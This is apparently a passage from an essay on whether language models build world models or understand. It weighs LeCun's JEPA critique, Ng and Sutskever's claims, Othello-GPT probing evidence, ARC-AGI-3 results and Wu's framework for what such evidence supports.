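Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a much bolder forecast. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He was already arguing against them in 2022, when he contrasted "word models" with "world models". As Dubois summarises the argument, language models can't plan because they predict tokens instead of states of the world. LeCun proposed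 a different kind of system, called JEPA, which predicts an internal description of what it will observe next, given an action.

Dubois replies that the argument confuses a model's interface with its representation. Othello-GPT takes in and puts out tokens, but in between it computes the state of a board. This seems right, so the fact that a model predicts tokens doesn't show that it has no states. Claude also chooses rhymes in advance, which counts against the claim that such a system can't plan at all.

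LeCun has a good answer, though, because he means something more demanding by planning. In his sense, a system plans when it internally predicts the state that each possible action would lead to, then predicts onwards from that state. Nobody has shown that Othello-GPT does this. When Brodjian and colleagues edited the position of a moving disc in another network, the change was gone one step later, so the edited position could not have served as the starting point for a simulation.

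Dubois agrees that current language models cannot do full planning of this kind, and disputes only whether it requires abandoning them. A network could predict several tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, or its own next internal state. Each of these changes is a step towards JEPA, and the network could still be trained on ordinary text. The remaining step is harder because it requires recordings of actions and their results. Dubois estimates that about 10⁹ such samples exist, compared with about 10¹³ tokens of text on the internet.

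The forecast about human-level intelligence is unresolved, partly because it is unclear which future systems would count as language models. If a developer keeps the transformer but trains it to predict its own next state, LeCun and his critics could both cite the result as support for their views.

### Ng, Sutskever and Hinton

In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter, *The Batch*, that "LLMs build world models". He took Othello-GPT as a compelling demonstration of this and concluded that language models understand the world to some extent. He acknowledged that there is no agreed scientific test of understanding (Wu 2026, *Map Users and Mapmakers*).

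Ng's statement is almost entirely about mechanism. It is hard to refute because he didn't say which tasks the models would succeed at. He also generalised from a small network trained on one game to models trained on all kinds of text. Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for language models to develop world models in the same way. Text would have to contain enough information about the relevant part of the world, and the training objective would have to put enough pressure on the network to use it. They didn't think either condition was guaranteed, and in 2024 they saw only limited evidence that most language models met them.

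Evidence since then supports a modest version of Ng's claim. Language models contain usable representations of quantities such as sums and dates, and of intermediate facts such as the state a city is in. Researchers have not found these representations joined into anything like a single model of the world.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given a reason to expect such representations. *Sutton's View* (2025) quotes him as arguing that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He grants that prediction is statistical, but argues that a system can compress the statistics well only if it works out what in the world produces them. A September 2025 article in Quanta Magazine reports that Sutskever, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah of Anthropic all found it obvious that a language model must contain a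 small-scale model of external reality.

Millière and Buckner use the sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 to explain Jacob Andreas's version of this argument. Storing the numbers one by one is less efficient than storing the fact that they are the prime numbers in order, which also gives the next number. A document likewise reflects its writer's beliefs and intentions, and a network that represents these can predict the rest of the text more efficiently than one that memorises phrases.

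The strength of Sutskever's argument depends on what it means to predict "well". If a model allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence, the proof by Vafa and colleagues comes very close to proving his claim, at least for behaviour. But a model can predict typical sequences almost perfectly and still miss a great deal about the underlying reality. Vafa and colleagues' Connect Four program was almost always right without any information about the board, and the network trained on planetary orbits predicted well without showing any sign of Newton's law.

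A defender can answer that shortcuts work much less well for text than for Connect Four. Few shortcuts help to predict the last line of a detective story or the result of an experiment, and a good model's remaining errors should be concentrated in such places. This is plausible, but the same reasoning implies that small differences in average prediction error can hide large differences in what models have learned. The argument gives a reason to look for world models in good predictors, but experiments are still needed to show whether they are there.

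### Success in unfamiliar environments

If language models only imitate familiar text, they should do badly in a new environment whose rules they have to discover. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with small interactive environments that come without instructions, so a system has to act to find out the rules and what counts as success.

According to the foundation's 2026 reports, humans can solve all of the environments. The best model scored 0.50% at the release in March, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup the foundation uses to compare models from different companies.

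None of the people discussed here had made a forecast about this benchmark. But Marcus wrote in 2025 that everything language models do is mimicry rather than thought based on world models, and it is difficult to see how mimicry alone could explain a rise from almost nothing to 62.7%. Millière and Buckner had written that models often seemed unable to go beyond tasks well represented in their training data. That was a fair description in 2024, but it now needs qualifying.

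It isn't clear from the score how the model achieved it. On the same day, the foundation reported that Astra scored 99.9% in a different setup, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text available to it at any one time). Both setups ran the same model, so its weights can't explain the difference of 37 percentage points. Part of the record of the environment may be in text that the surrounding software keeps available for the model to reread, rather than in the model's activations.

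An older result is similarly ambiguous. Millière and Buckner describe a test in which GPT-4 wrote small text games that simulated everyday tasks such as building a campfire. Its programs ran 28% of the time on the first attempt and 57% of the time when it could read the error messages and correct itself. Millière and Buckner call this very tentative evidence that GPT-4 represents how objects in the game interact. But the error messages roughly doubled its score without giving it a better model of campfires.

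Benchmarks have other well-known weaknesses. The answers may be in the training data, or developers may have trained for the type of task being tested. A test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. GPT-3, for example, did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard stories about characters with false beliefs, but its performance dropped sharply when another researcher made minor changes to the stories. The new environments in ARC-AGI-3 reduce the risk of memorised answers, but they don't rule out a large stock of general heuristics for exploring games.

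*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) connects the deflationary view with "Blockhead", philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that seems intelligent but looks up all its responses in a gigantic table. Success in new environments is strong evidence against anything as simple as a table, but much weaker evidence against a flexible collection of rules. Researchers would have to edit the model's activations to tell those rules apart from a world model. Astra's weights are not public, so only OpenAI or researchers with its permission could do this.

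The same caution applies to failures. Astra's failures in the standard setup could come from losing track of a long history, and its higher score with OpenAI's features suggests some of them did. But Millière and Buckner note that this excuse needs independent support, because otherwise a defender could use it to explain away any failure.

### From a board to understanding

Even if the inflationist is right about the board, it is a further claim that Othello-GPT understands Othello. Part of the difficulty is that the field has no consensus on what it would mean for something to understand, as Keyon Vafa told the Harvard Gazette in *Does AI understand?* (2025). In the same article, the philosopher Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world, as a person who says "It's raining" has usually felt rain. By that standard, no representation of the board could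 be enough, however accurate it was.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, regard world models as an advance over surface correlations, but argue from case studies that such models don't adequately characterise human understanding. According to Wu, they ask whether representing states and the transitions between them captures the insights that explain those transitions.

In Othello, a disc in a corner can never flip, because no player can place discs on both sides of it. This is why good players fight for the corners. A program could apply the rules perfectly and predict the result of every move without representing this general fact anywhere. If understanding the game includes grasping such explanations, representing the board and rules perfectly would not be enough.

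An inflationist could reply that a network may represent explanations as well as states. That is possible, but researchers would have to look for those explanations. The experiments on Othello-GPT tested for the states of squares, recent flips and illegal moves, so they provide no direct evidence for or against this reply.

Wu asks what follows if a network does have rich content and uses it well. Suppose two systems have the same correct map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before. Each system then receives reports on a different set of paths between six places, covering all 15 possible connections. The first records them in a new map, while the second keeps its old map and cannot replace it.

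Before the reports arrived, nobody could have told the two systems apart by asking about the old map. A system may therefore be able to use a map without being able to make one. Wu extends this point to distinguish what each kind of evidence supports.

| What researchers have established | What this supports | What needs further support |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations | It can recognise that thing across those variations | It can learn new distinctions from evidence |
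| It applies a rule or structure by a mechanism that works under known conditions | It can handle untested cases under those conditions | It could have discovered the rule or structure |
| It repeatedly learns rules from complete descriptions | It can learn from descriptions | It can learn the same rules from examples |
| It repeatedly learns rules from sufficient examples | It can learn from such examples | It can choose which examples to look for |
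| It keeps what it has learned across certain interruptions | It can retain information under those conditions | It can retain it for longer or in other settings |

Wu places Othello-GPT in the second row. The interventions of Li and colleagues support the claim that the network has a board and uses it to predict moves, but not the claim that the trained network could infer another game's rules from examples. The network did acquire its board from examples, but it did so through a training procedure that no longer operates once training is over. On this analysis, Ng's statement is correct if it refers to the demonstrated use of the board, and unsupported if it suggests a broader ability to learn about new worlds.

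Even the second row may give too much credit. Wu's map user deserves credit for untested routes because its search procedure provably finds the shortest one. Nobody has a comparable proof for Othello-GPT, and neurons such as L1N421 follow rules that are wrong in some positions. Wu allows a weaker, fallible kind of credit for approximate networks, limited to a specified range of inputs. That range seems wide for the network trained on random games, but for the one trained on championship games it would have to exclude games with a few unusual moves.

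ARC-AGI-3 belongs further down the table because a system has to choose actions that reveal the rules. Success on it is evidence of the ability that the fourth row leaves open. Wu's account of an earlier ARC test credits the whole system that took the test, including any search procedure or other software around the model. By that account, credit for Astra's 99.9% goes to the model together with OpenAI's context features.

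An inflationist can object that people rarely discover the rules of a game either. Most players learn Othello from somebody else, and nobody says they fail to understand it just because they could not have invented it. Wu accepts this point and makes a claim only about which abilities a given piece of evidence supports, not about what understanding requires.

The deflationist's best answer is that human players bring other abilities to the game. A person who has learned Othello can usually pick up a variant after hearing one new rule, explain why a move was illegal, or notice that an opponent has cheated. Othello-GPT cannot be given a rule in words, and its input fits only one game, so a researcher could not show it several games of a new variant and ask it to continue another. It would need more training to learn the variant, and the test would then measure the training procedure as much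 as what the network had learned about the original game.
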